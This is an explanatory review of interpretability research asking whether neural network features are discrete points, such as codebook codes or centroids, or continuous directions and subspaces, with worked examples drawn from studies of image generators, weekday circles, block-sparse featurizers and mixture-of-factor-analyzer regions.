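In a room with 15 rows and 20 columns, one codebook could identify the row and another the column, using 35 codes in total instead of 300. This was unlikely to happen in the experiment because each codebook had more codes than the room had squares, so a single codebook could identify every square. The colours of the squares also followed no pattern by row or column, so knowing the row and the column separately was of little use for predicting the next colour. The result shows that parallel codebooks don't produce composition by themselves, but it leaves open whether they would with fewer codes and a task that rewards composition.

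### Image generators and unseen combinations

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, tested whether image generators could produce combinations of properties they hadn't been trained on. Most of their experiments used simple pictures with three properties, each with two possible values. They trained the generators on some of the eight combinations and asked for the others, including some that differed from every training combination in two properties. Separate classifiers then checked whether each picture had the requested properties.

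These image generators first compress pictures with a tokenizer, which may contain a codebook, and then learn to generate the compressed form. The researchers compared two well-known generators and two intermediate designs that change one element at a time.

| Generator | Learns by filling in hidden parts | What it predicts | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | yes | which code comes from the codebook | weak |
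| GIVT | yes | continuous vectors, as a mixture of bell curves | much better |
| MAR | yes | continuous vectors, by removing noise step by step | strong |
| DiT | no | continuous vectors, by removing noise step by step | strong |

The large improvement came with the switch from predicting codes to predicting continuous vectors. By the end of training, DiT handled new combinations about equally well whether or not its tokenizer had learned with a codebook. This doesn't show that codes combine as well as continuous vectors, because the continuous models in the comparison of generators received the tokenizer's vectors from before quantization, so they weren't working with codes.

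Predicting codes probably works less well because code numbers have no distances between them. Suppose the right code stands for red, and the codebook also has a slightly darker red and a blue. A generator that gives the right code a probability of 60% has a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, whether the other 40% goes to the darker red or to the blue. A loss based on distance would penalize the darker red only slightly. Farid and colleagues suspect that this smoother feedback helps a network keep properties separate, but say they can only speculate about the mechanism.

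Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of the training objective from that of the format, because a generator that predicts codes also receives codes as input. In a further experiment that separates the two better, they kept MaskGIT's codes but added a second objective, which required the network to predict its own continuous activations for the hidden parts of the picture. MaskGIT then did clearly better on new combinations, though not as well as the continuous generators, and fewer of its attention heads responded to several unrelated properties. Part of its weakness therefore came from its original training objective rather than from the codes themselves.

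DiT also produced new combinations less reliably when the researchers told it only which of two categories a property fell into, instead of its exact value. Leaving out one label in ten at random reduced reliability more, and doing both reduced it most. This is a mixed result for codes, because the pictures still showed the exact values and the network had to work out from them what the labels left out.

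These findings may not carry over to codebook transformers. A layer in Tamkin and colleagues' networks never has to predict a code number. The version of TDB that predicts its next code also learns from the distance between vectors, and ConceptLM has a continuous target. These networks avoid the kind of training objective that seems to have hurt MaskGIT, so they could compose better than it does, but nobody appears to have tested them on withheld combinations.

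The evidence from more realistic tasks is thin. On videos of driving, Farid and colleagues withheld left and right turns at one time of day. The continuous generator produced the missing combinations between 2.5 and just over 3 times as often as the discrete one, though neither did so reliably. In a card game, they trained a small Llama model on two special rules separately, then tested it on problems that used both. It solved 12.33% of them when it reasoned in continuous vectors and 4.87% when it wrote its reasoning in words. In Chang and colleagues' arithmetic tests, codes worked better than continuous vectors, but those tests weren't designed to combine rules that the model had learned separately.

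## Concepts that come in degrees

A review can be mildly or very positive, a house can be any size, and the chance of rain can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A code is either in the sum or not, so it has no obvious way to express these differences of degree. This is the main objection to features-as-points, and Tamkin and colleagues say they share the concern.

### The cost of replacing a scale with codes

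Suppose sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and a layer has *n* codes for it. The best arrangement puts one code in the middle of each of *n* equal cells, so five codes would sit at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A text at 0.6 lies on the border between two cells, 0.1 away from the code on either side. Each cell is 1/*n* wide, so the largest error is half of that, 1/(2*n*). A single scale therefore needs few codes, since 50 bring the largest error down to 0.01.

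Concepts with several dimensions need many more codes if each code has to stand for a complete combination, because the numbers of levels multiply, as with the coloured shapes. Ten levels each of hue, saturation and brightness require 1,000 codes, and a quantity with *d* dimensions needs *n*ᵈ codes to keep the error in every dimension within 1/(2*n*).

| Largest error in each dimension | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
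|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 codes | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| 0.05 | 10 codes | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 codes | 2,500 | 125,000 | 6,250,000 |

Representing one four-dimensional concept to within 0.05 would use every code in an attention head's codebook in Tamkin and colleagues' language models. Choosing one of those codes takes only 14 bits, so capacity is less of a problem than learning. Each code gets little training, and later layers have to learn what each one means. With a direction, a later neuron needs only one weight, which it can learn from texts where the concept's value is 0.2 or 0.8 and then apply to a text where it is 0.5.

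Product quantization again avoids most of this cost, since four codebooks of ten codes would be enough for ten levels in each dimension.

How much this matters also depends on how much precision a network needs. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, rounded the activations of the image model DINOv3 more and more coarsely and measured how well simple read-outs still worked. Performance at classifying images and marking out objects hardly dropped until the rounded activations preserved only about 80% of the original variance. For estimating depth, which is a continuous quantity, the activations had to preserve about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of the original accuracy.

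Neither figure requires many levels. For a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, *n* levels preserve 1 − 1/*n*² of the variance, which is 75% for two levels, 89% for three and 94% for four. This is only a rough guide because real activations aren't spread evenly, but it suggests that coarse levels may be enough for many purposes.

### Three replies and how well anyone has tested them

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a codebook network could express degrees by activating several codes at once, using codes on nearby tokens, or having a separate code for each level.

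A layer could use several codes at once to represent how positive a text is, such as "at least slightly positive" and "at least fairly positive", with more codes active for stronger sentiment. People could read these codes easily, but a glowing review might use all eight of a head's active codes and leave none for its topic. A more compact scheme has four pairs of codes, worth 0 or 1/2, 0 or 1/4, 0 or 1/8, and 0 or 1/16. Choosing one code from each pair gives 16 levels with eight codes. But the code worth 1/16 would be active at every other level of the scale, so people could learn almost nothing from it about whether a text is positive.

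Nearby tokens could help represent degrees because attention heads take averages. If a sentiment code is active on three of ten tokens, a head that weights all ten equally receives 0.3 times the code's vector. However, if the head has a codebook, its output must pass through it, so the 0.3 is preserved only if the head's codes can represent it.

The simplest scheme is a separate code for each level, but the selection rule makes this difficult. Because the cosine ignores length, activation vectors of (0.2, 0) and (0.9, 0) always lead to the same choice of code. The network can avoid this by adding a constant component in another direction. The vectors (0.2, 1) and (0.9, 1) are about 31 degrees apart, so different codes can fit them best. Training adjusts the network as well as the codes, so the network could learn to do this.

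Tamkin and colleagues didn't test any of these schemes directly. They found that the codebook models predict text well overall, but this is weak support for them because few predictions depend on the exact degree of anything. The components without codebooks could also carry degrees as continuous numbers.

Accuracy rose when more codes were active at once, as expected under the first scheme, but the extra codes could equally have represented extra features. The fighting code that was active on neighbouring words is no evidence about degrees either. The researchers left steering sentiment to future work. A good test would be to check, on reviews with star ratings, whether the codes alone predict the rating and whether swapping a code moves the model's prediction by one star.

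### A robot that chooses its actions from codes

*The Compression Gap* (Shiba, 2026) tested what happens when a discrete bottleneck has to carry continuous quantities. Shiba trained policies, networks that turn camera images into movements, on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each policy predicts 32 actions at a time, and each action has seven numbers for position, orientation and grip.

Diffusion Policy produces these numbers directly. OAT, the other type of policy, outputs eight codes from a set of 1,000, and a decoder turns them into actions. Eight codes carry at most about 80 bits for 224 numbers, or roughly a third of a bit per number. Shiba then replaced the image-processing vision encoder, ResNet-18, with a better one, SigLIP. ResNet-18 describes an image with 64 numbers, and SigLIP uses 1,152. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

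| Actions | Policy size | ResNet-18 | SigLIP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | medium | 36.4% | 57.6% | 21.2 |
| Continuous | large | 44.0% | 70.0% | 26.0 |
| Codes | medium | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 |
| Codes | large | 48.0% | 58.4% | 10.4 |

The better encoder helped the continuous policies much more than those with codes. Shiba's explanation is that the codes are the narrowest point in the system, so extra visual information can't get past them. With two other strong encoders, the medium continuous policy reached 62.8% and 63.8%, while the policy with codes fell to 44.2% and 51.0%.

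A narrow bottleneck can hide the advantage of a good encoder, but it can't explain why the medium policy with codes beat the continuous one by 17 points when both used the weaker encoder. The two methods must also differ in how easily they learn.

Shiba tried larger codebooks to test the explanation. With 1,920 codes, the gain from the better encoder rose to 15.2 points, but mainly because the result with the weaker encoder dropped to 42.6%. With 4,375 codes, the gain fell back to 4.0 points. Each figure is the best of several evaluations from one training run, and with 500 attempts per evaluation, chance typically shifts the difference between two scores by about 3 points. The contrast between the two types of policy is probably real, but the codebook experiment doesn't establish its cause. A more direct test would pass the demonstrators' movements through the codes and see whether the robot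 still succeeds.

The study is only loosely relevant to concepts. Its codes describe the policy's output, where a small error can make a gripper miss a cup. A network may not need to represent how positive a review is nearly as precisely. The 1,000 codes are also combinations of four coordinates, rounded to 8, 5, 5 and 5 ordered levels, so they are more like coarse directions than unordered points. Shiba blames the codebook's capacity, not discreteness itself, and a continuous channel limited to 80 bits might have done no better.

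### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts that come in degrees don't fit on a single direction. If a layer placed the days of the week along a line from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, Sunday and Monday would be as far apart as possible, even though they are neighbours. A circle, which needs two dimensions, can place every day equally close to the next, so that moving two days ahead is always a turn of about 103 degrees.

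*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. When one is at its maximum, the other has to be zero.

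To find such features, the researchers grouped sparse autoencoder directions that pointed in similar ways and examined each group. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century. The groups containing these circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers found few other features that they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are rare or they missed them with this method.

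They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. They moved the activation vector to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average value. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

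The model therefore uses the circle to identify the day in the question, but it may not do the sum by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B handles months with ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly.

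### A ring or seven spokes

Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moved the activation vector slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously, with Monday evening lying between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) and found that the days behave more like seven separate states.

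Stating a clock time moved the vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. When the researchers moved the vector halfway towards the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by about a minute or less. Moving it the same distance along a separate early–late direction, outside the plane of the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The time of day therefore had something close to its own direction.

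Uncertainty about the day moved the vector towards the centre of the circle rather than into the space between days. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector stayed in line with one of the two days. When both days were equally likely, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such curves match distances between the model's outputs, which had seemed to support a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues found that this smooth relationship appears when researchers steer at layers close to the output. When they steered at the second layer, the output barely changed near each day but switched quickly between days.

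For weekdays, then, the day itself behaves like a point and certainty about it like a strength. The main limitation, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, is that there are only seven days, whereas a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, could fill its whole curve.

### When strength shows position

Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences. The networks encoded each symbol's position in the strength of its representation, so a larger value for A meant that A came earlier, not that there was more of it. The researchers call these "onion" representations because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

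With 30 symbols and nine positions, an onion needs only 30 directions, instead of the 270 needed to give each combination its own. But the network can only read the symbols in order. It outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives that symbol as its next input and removes it from memory, which leaves the next symbol as the largest. Probes designed to read the whole sequence at once failed, even when non-linear, while a probe that removed one symbol at a time was about 98% accurate.

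Swaps based on the onion scheme also worked about 95% of the time in the two largest networks, which had separate directions for each position. A successful intervention therefore doesn't always show which format a network uses. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the onion scheme could also arise in transformers, which have to fit many features into a limited space, but they didn't test this.

### Blocks of directions

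Sparse autoencoders represent multidimensional features poorly because each feature they learn is a single direction. They tend to cover a curve with many directions, each active on a short stretch of it. For example, *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) describes an autoencoder for a small Gemma model with features that were most active at particular depths of nested brackets. This resembles the scheme with one code per level, but it doesn't establish that the network itself uses points, since an autoencoder could produce the same pattern from a curve.

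The pattern may come from the tool instead. Fel and colleagues built block-sparse featurizers, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use blocks of directions as units. The featurizer keeps the *k* blocks with the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. If three blocks have the coordinates (3, −4), (1, 0) and (0, 2), their lengths are 5, 1 and 2, so with *k* = 1 only (3, −4) remains. A block's length shows how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which version of it.

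They applied this to InceptionV1, where earlier researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different angles. One block covered every angle, so the separate neurons and autoencoder features each appear to capture part of one continuous feature.

On artificial data with known curves, the blocks recovered 93–97% of each feature's variance, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder. Blocks also gave shorter descriptions of DINOv3's activations, partly because identifying which 4 of 1,000 three-direction blocks are active takes about 35 bits, while identifying which 12 of 3,000 separate directions are active takes about 110. The descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block. Blocks allowed 16 dimensions effectively used about three on average. In a less technical account, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal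 and Byun conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, though they don't consider this a final answer.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) also found that blocks did better than a sparse autoencoder, recovering 77% of the variance against 36% in their own artificial data. But some curved features were split between two blocks, and some blocks held up to three unrelated straight-line features. A block holding three of these would seem to contain one three-dimensional concept. Fel and colleagues' average could therefore be too high, or too low if many concepts are split.

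Language models may also differ from vision models, which process images of a three-dimensional world. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that the dominant concepts in language models are often roughly linear, with a long tail of more complicated ones. Some of these complicated concepts consist of separate clusters within a shared subspace, which is closer to the view of features as points.

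### What each view has to add

| Case | Directions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Nothing | Several codes, or one for each level |
| Weekdays | A plane instead of a line | Nothing for the day, but levels for certainty |
| Onion representations | Strength can identify an item as well as show a degree | A code for each symbol at each position |
| Visual concepts with several dimensions | A subspace for each concept | *n*ᵈ codes, or a codebook for each dimension |

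Engels and colleagues propose the change the direction view needs. The activation vector is still a sum of a few features from a long list, but each feature contributes a position in its own small subspace, and different subspaces are nearly perpendicular. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes a similar picture, a sum of shapes, only some of which are straight lines, and calls it the "weak linear representation hypothesis". This differs from Smith's weak version, which is only the claim that some features are directions.

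With this change, features still add together, but a feature no longer has to lie along a single line. The view also becomes harder to refute, because a large enough subspace can hold any shape, including seven separate points. It stays testable only if it limits the number of dimensions and explains what movement within the subspace means. Onion representations still don't fit, because all the positions in the sequence share the same subspace.

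The main problem for the point view is the number of codes it would need. If a model had 32,000 concepts with three dimensions each, ten levels per dimension would require 32 million codes, compared with 3.84 million in Tamkin and colleagues' larger language model. Four levels would require about 2 million, or 384,000 if each dimension had a separate codebook. The codes would also need an order so that later layers could treat neighbouring levels as similar, and ordered codes would be close to directions.

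## How ordinary networks arrange their activations

The design of an ordinary network does not force its features to be points or directions, so researchers have to describe the activation vectors it produces on real inputs and test whether the description matches its behaviour. The strictest point format fits badly, since a frozen language model lost almost half its accuracy when Tamkin and colleagues replaced its attention outputs with sums of codes. Other researchers have tried looser versions that still use locations but allow continuous variation around them.

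### Regions cut out by neurons

The earliest of these versions uses neurons to define its regions. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary, and on the other side its output grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The boundaries of many neurons cut latent space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. The same neurons are active throughout a polytope, so the network computes a single linear function there. Ten neurons can cut a plane into up to 56 polytopes, and the number grows quickly with more neurons and dimensions.

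In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed polytopes as the basic units of interpretation. They argued that a direction's meaning can change when an activation vector crosses a polytope boundary. In their experiments, groups of polytopes often had a single meaning where directions did not, and boundaries were densest between inputs with different meanings.

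One objection is that there are far too many polytopes to interpret one by one, which is why the researchers had to group them. Earlier studies reviewed in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that trained networks create far fewer polytopes than the theoretical maximum, but the arrangement depends heavily on how training went. Many language models also use smooth activation functions, which don't create exact boundaries between polytopes.

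A more basic problem is that crossing a polytope boundary may have little effect. Suppose a neuron outputs *x* − 2 when *x* is above 2 and zero otherwise. It outputs 0 at *x* = 1.99 and 0.01 at *x* = 2.01, so the input to later layers barely changes. A codebook's output jumps at the border between two codes. Polytopes are mathematically precise regions, but they don't give a network separate states the way codes do.

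### A centroid and an offset

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, learn regions from the activation vectors instead. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that describes data as a collection of elongated clouds. Each cloud has a centroid and a few directions in which it is stretched. The model describes an activation vector *x* in region *k* as

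*x* = *μ*ₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + *ε*

Here *μ*ₖ is the region's centroid, the columns of *W*ₖ are its local directions, *z* gives the distance along each direction, and *ε* is whatever the directions don't account for.

Suppose the region for films has its centroid at (4, 1) and a single local direction, (0.6, 0.8), which runs from comedy to horror. The activation vector (5.2, 2.6) equals (4, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8), so it represents a horror film 2 units from the centroid. The vector (3.4, 0.2) lies 1 unit from the centroid in the opposite direction, toward comedy. In the region for cookery, (0.6, 0.8) might mean something else or nothing. When a region has several local directions, only the subspace they span is meaningful, because rotating the directions within that subspace leaves the cloud unchanged.

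MFA is therefore close to a codebook with *k* = 1 and a continuous correction. It gives each region a probability and can blend several regions, but one usually accounts for most of the result.

Shafran and colleagues fitted these models to two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, ten local directions per region and 100 million activation vectors. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others covered a broad theme, such as films of many genres. In Gemma, adding regions produced mostly narrow ones, while Llama's regions stayed mainly broad even with 32,000.

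Concepts often covered several regions. Happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. When a language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three.

These findings don't show that activation vectors form separate clusters. MFA divides any data, even a smooth cloud without gaps, into as many regions as the researcher requests. We would expect neighbouring regions of such a cloud to have related themes too.

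Choosing one region at a time also brings back the problem of new combinations. If football texts and cookery texts have separate regions, each region needs its own local direction for "in French", and what the model learns about French from football texts doesn't carry over to cookery texts. Block-sparse featurizers avoid this by adding several small subspaces together.

### How much of the description people can understand

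Shafran and colleagues compared MFA with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by splitting 50 activation vectors per method into parts and checking which parts people could interpret. They then divided the summed length of the interpretable parts by the summed length of all parts. This share averaged 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs.

However, the two methods had to meet different criteria. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if an existing description of it fitted the text. A language model made most of these judgements, after being checked against human annotators. For the MFA offset, annotators compared the ten nearest activation vectors in the region's local space with the ten farthest. The offset passed if the text shared a concept with the nearest ten that was absent or much weaker in the farthest ten.

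The neighbour test for MFA offsets is easier to pass than the test for SAE features. An offset combines ten directions and can pass because of any resemblance among its neighbours, whereas each SAE feature has to match a description written in advance. MFA also has only two parts, a centroid and an offset. If the centroid has length 9 and the offset has length 3, an interpretable centroid gives an interpretable share of 9/12 = 0.75 even if nobody can interpret the offset. Applying the neighbour test to SAE features too would make the comparison fairer.

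The score of 0.96 also excludes *ε*, which is large. Replacing each activation vector with its nearest k-means centroid gave errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as MFA's, so the ten local directions remove only about a quarter to a third of the error that centroids alone leave. Most of the variation within a region is still in *ε*, where it can't lower the score.

SAEs leave out information too. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstructed activation vectors more accurately in every setting, but their figures are mixed. At layer 8 of Llama, MFA was more accurate, with an error of 0.004 to 0.005 compared with 0.023 for the SAE. At layer 18 of Gemma, MFA with 32,000 regions was slightly more accurate than the SAE. The SAE was more accurate in the other two layers.

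### Locating facts about cities

A better test of a description is whether its parts match the parts the network computes with. In the RAVEL benchmark, researchers try to edit a model's activations to change one fact about a city, such as its continent, without changing others. A second benchmark uses multiple-choice questions and targets the model's record of the right answer's position.

The table shows accuracy in percent. PCA is principal component analysis. DBM and DAS are supervised methods, which use labelled examples to find where the information is.

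| Model | Target | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
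| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task and came close to DAS on most facts about cities. Part of its lead may come from the training data, since Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs on the benchmark's training examples, while the SAEs had been trained on general text. They reported MFA results for the best settings. Both methods used labelled examples to select which parts of each model to use.

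The researchers then used only the centroids in Gemma. Accuracy on cities hardly changed, at 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. Accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. They conclude that the region is enough to identify facts about a city, while finer information depends on the position within the region.

A further experiment weakens this apparent evidence that a city's continent is a point. Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single factor analyzer to all the data, which amounts to an MFA with one region and one set of directions. It matched the full MFA on cities. Since centroids alone did as well as directions without separate centroids, we can't tell from these tasks which format the network uses.

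On answer position, the single factor analyzer reached only 35%, which Shafran and colleagues take as support for local regions. However, PCA also uses a single set of directions for all inputs, and it scored 78%. The single factor analyzer had at most 50 directions, as many as one region of the full model, so it may have failed because it had too few.

### Moving towards a place

A centroid is an absolute location, which suggests a different way of steering. Instead of adding a vector, Shafran and colleagues move the activation vector part of the way to the centroid:

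new *x* = (1 − *α*)*x* + *αμ*

For example, if *x* is (0, 3) and the centroid *μ* is (4, 1), *α* = 0.5 gives (2, 2). With *α* = 1, every input ends at (4, 1), so the intervention has a natural endpoint. Adding (4, 1) to *x* would instead give (4, 4), and adding twice that vector would give (8, 5), which is farther from the centroid than *x* is.

The second intervention adds a local offset *Wv* to *x*, where *v* sets the distance along each local direction. In Llama, moving towards the centroid of the film region made words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely. Moving along individual local directions did the same for narrower groups, such as "detective", "espionage" and "spy". These are selected examples, and the main steering test used only the centroids.

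In that test, the models continued the words "I think that" while the researchers steered them towards one of 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE features per layer. A judge model rated how well the text matched the concept's description and how fluent it was, and the researchers used the score from the best steering strength for each concept. MFA roughly doubled the SAEs' median score in Gemma. In Llama it raised the median by about a third on average, although layer 8 was an exception. MFA scored higher because its texts matched the concepts more closely, even though they were usually somewhat less fluent. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than either method, as did a supervised steering method called ReFT-r1.

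The methods differed in what they steered with and how they steered. A smaller test on 100 centroids and 100 features at layer 18 of Gemma separates these two differences. Its results are average combined scores.

| | Moving towards the vector | Adding the vector |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroid | 0.240 | 0.124 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.195 |

The choice of intervention mattered much more for centroids. Shafran and colleagues take this to mean that centroids mainly encode absolute positions. But a centroid also contains what all activation vectors have in common. If the average activation vector is (3, 1) and the film centroid is (4, 1), adding the centroid mostly adds the average a second time, and only the difference, (1, 0), is specific to films. Adding only that difference would be a fairer test of whether the network represents film as a point or a direction.

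### Mixtures of landmarks

MFA places each activation vector mainly in one region. Fel and colleagues propose that an activation vector combines positions in several regions. They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that was trained on unlabeled images and represents each small patch of an image as a token.

The researchers began with an SAE of 32,000 features, about eight of them active per token. The features were less spread out than the usual direction view predicts. Many overlapped more than random vectors would, and some formed almost exactly opposite pairs, such as the features for white shirts and black shirts. Three features that recorded position were active across the whole dataset. The patches of a single image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even after the researchers removed position information.

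Their alternative is the Minkowski representation hypothesis. A layer has groups of landmarks, called archetypes, and each activation vector is a sum of mixtures from a few of these groups:

*x* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢⱼ, with every *z*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ = 1 in each active group *i*

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is archetype *j* in group *i*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is its share of the mixture. Suppose one group contains rabbit at (4, 0) and cat at (0, 4), and another contains dark at (0, 0) and bright at (1, 1). A patch that is three-quarters rabbit, one-quarter cat and halfway between dark and bright has the vector (3, 1) + (0.5, 0.5) = (3.5, 1.5).

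If each group gives its whole weight to one archetype, this is a sum of codes, one from each active group. Intermediate weights allow a concept to be present to a degree, which codes don't. Unlike the strength of a direction, a weight can't exceed 1, so "rabbit" has an end point. Fel and colleagues write that under this hypothesis concepts are "no longer Directions, but Points and Regions".

The name comes from the Minkowski sum of several shapes, which is the set of all points made by adding one point from each shape. The mixtures of three archetypes fill a triangle, for example, and an activation vector is a sum of points from several such shapes.

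Fel and colleagues point out that attention produces sums of this kind. Each head outputs a weighted average of the vectors it fetches, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies within the shape they span. The layer then adds the outputs of all its heads. This argument is correct but doesn't fully support the hypothesis, under which the archetypes stay the same across images. The vectors a head fetches change with every image, and so do the shapes they span. The residual stream also contains contributions from MLP blocks, which don't compute averages.

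The researchers offer three observations from DINOv2, which they describe as preliminary:

- **Paths between tokens.** Straight lines between two activation vectors quickly left the area where real ones occur. Paths that went through neighbouring activation vectors stayed close to it.
- **Few archetypes per image.** Mixtures of ten archetypes, fitted separately to each image, reproduced its patches more accurately than the SAE did.
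- **Groups.** Archetypes tended to be active together in clusters, as separate groups would predict.

The first observation fits the hypothesis only with an extra assumption. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is also convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The line can leave the data only if different tokens use different groups of archetypes, which the hypothesis allows, or if parts of the shape are empty. The winding paths are also weak evidence, because the researchers built them from real activation vectors.

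The second observation mainly shows that the patches of one image vary in few ways. All mixtures of ten archetypes lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions. PCA finds the best-fitting space of that size, so nine ordinary directions added to the image's average would fit the patches at least as well. The SAE also had to use the same features for every image, while the archetypes could differ between images.

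DINOv2 may also be unusually favourable to landmarks because, during training, it compares images and patches with two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes. Fel and colleagues cite this comparison as a reason to expect archetypes, but it also makes their result harder to extend to language models, which don't normally train this way.

### Why the shapes may not be unique

Fel and colleagues also prove that the activation vectors of one layer generally don't determine which shapes produced them. Suppose the vectors fill a hexagon with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1). Two different sets of shapes produce exactly this hexagon:

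| Shapes | Corners of each shape | What they could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Three line segments | (0, 0) and (1, 0); (0, 0) and (0, 1); (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Three concepts, each varying along one direction |
| Two triangles | (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1); (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) | Two concepts, each a mixture of three archetypes |

The proof uses the fact that the distance a Minkowski sum extends in any direction is the total of the distances its component shapes extend in that direction. The total doesn't determine the individual distances, just as 6 can be 1 + 5 or 2 + 4.

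This matters for the dispute because the segments describe the hexagon in terms of directions and the triangles in terms of landmarks. The density of activation vectors in different parts of the hexagon might favour one description. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers, which could show how the network built each vector.

The hypothesis predicts that steering an activation vector towards an archetype will strengthen the concept until the vector reaches the archetype, and that steering further will weaken it. Shafran and colleagues got better results by moving towards centroids, which fits this prediction. However, strong steering could also fail because it pushes activations outside the range that later layers received in training, and this is just as likely if concepts are directions.

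### Codebooks fitted to existing models

Other researchers fit codebooks to language models without changing the models' weights. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* presents CLVQ-VAE, which replaces each activation vector from a lower layer with one of 400 codes and uses the codes to predict the activation vectors of a higher layer. During training, it chooses at random among the five nearest codes, with closer ones more likely, so that more of the codebook stays in use.

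To test a code, the researchers find the word that most influenced the model's prediction, look up its code and remove the code's direction from the vector for the whole text. Removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 2), for example, leaves (0, 2). They then measure how much worse a separate classifier does on the altered vector. CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, more than any rival method, and clustering did so in 3.

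The most striking result came from film reviews in the model RoBERTa, where the classifier's accuracy fell by 93%, to 5.9%. Reviews are either positive or negative, so a classifier with no information should still be right about half the time. Removing the direction therefore seems to have moved the vectors to the opposite side of the classifier's boundary instead of erasing the sentiment. Accuracy fell much less in Llama-2-7B, by 13.3%, 5.9% and 1.6% on the three datasets.

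The codes contain information that people can use. Fourteen annotators saw only word clouds of the words that shared a code and guessed whether the model had judged a review positive or negative. They matched the model's prediction 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from clustering, but the test covered only 19 sentences. The word "entertainment" received one code in a negative review and a different one in a positive review. Each of these codes seems to combine topic and sentiment, because a layer with only one active code has to represent both with that code.

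Yu and colleagues developed a simpler method, VQLC, which reconstructs the same layer it reads. After training, it represents each concept by the average of the vectors assigned to a code, so its concepts are centroids. They tested these concepts in the same way, by removing a direction. VQLC changed the model's confidence the most in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset in their main comparison.

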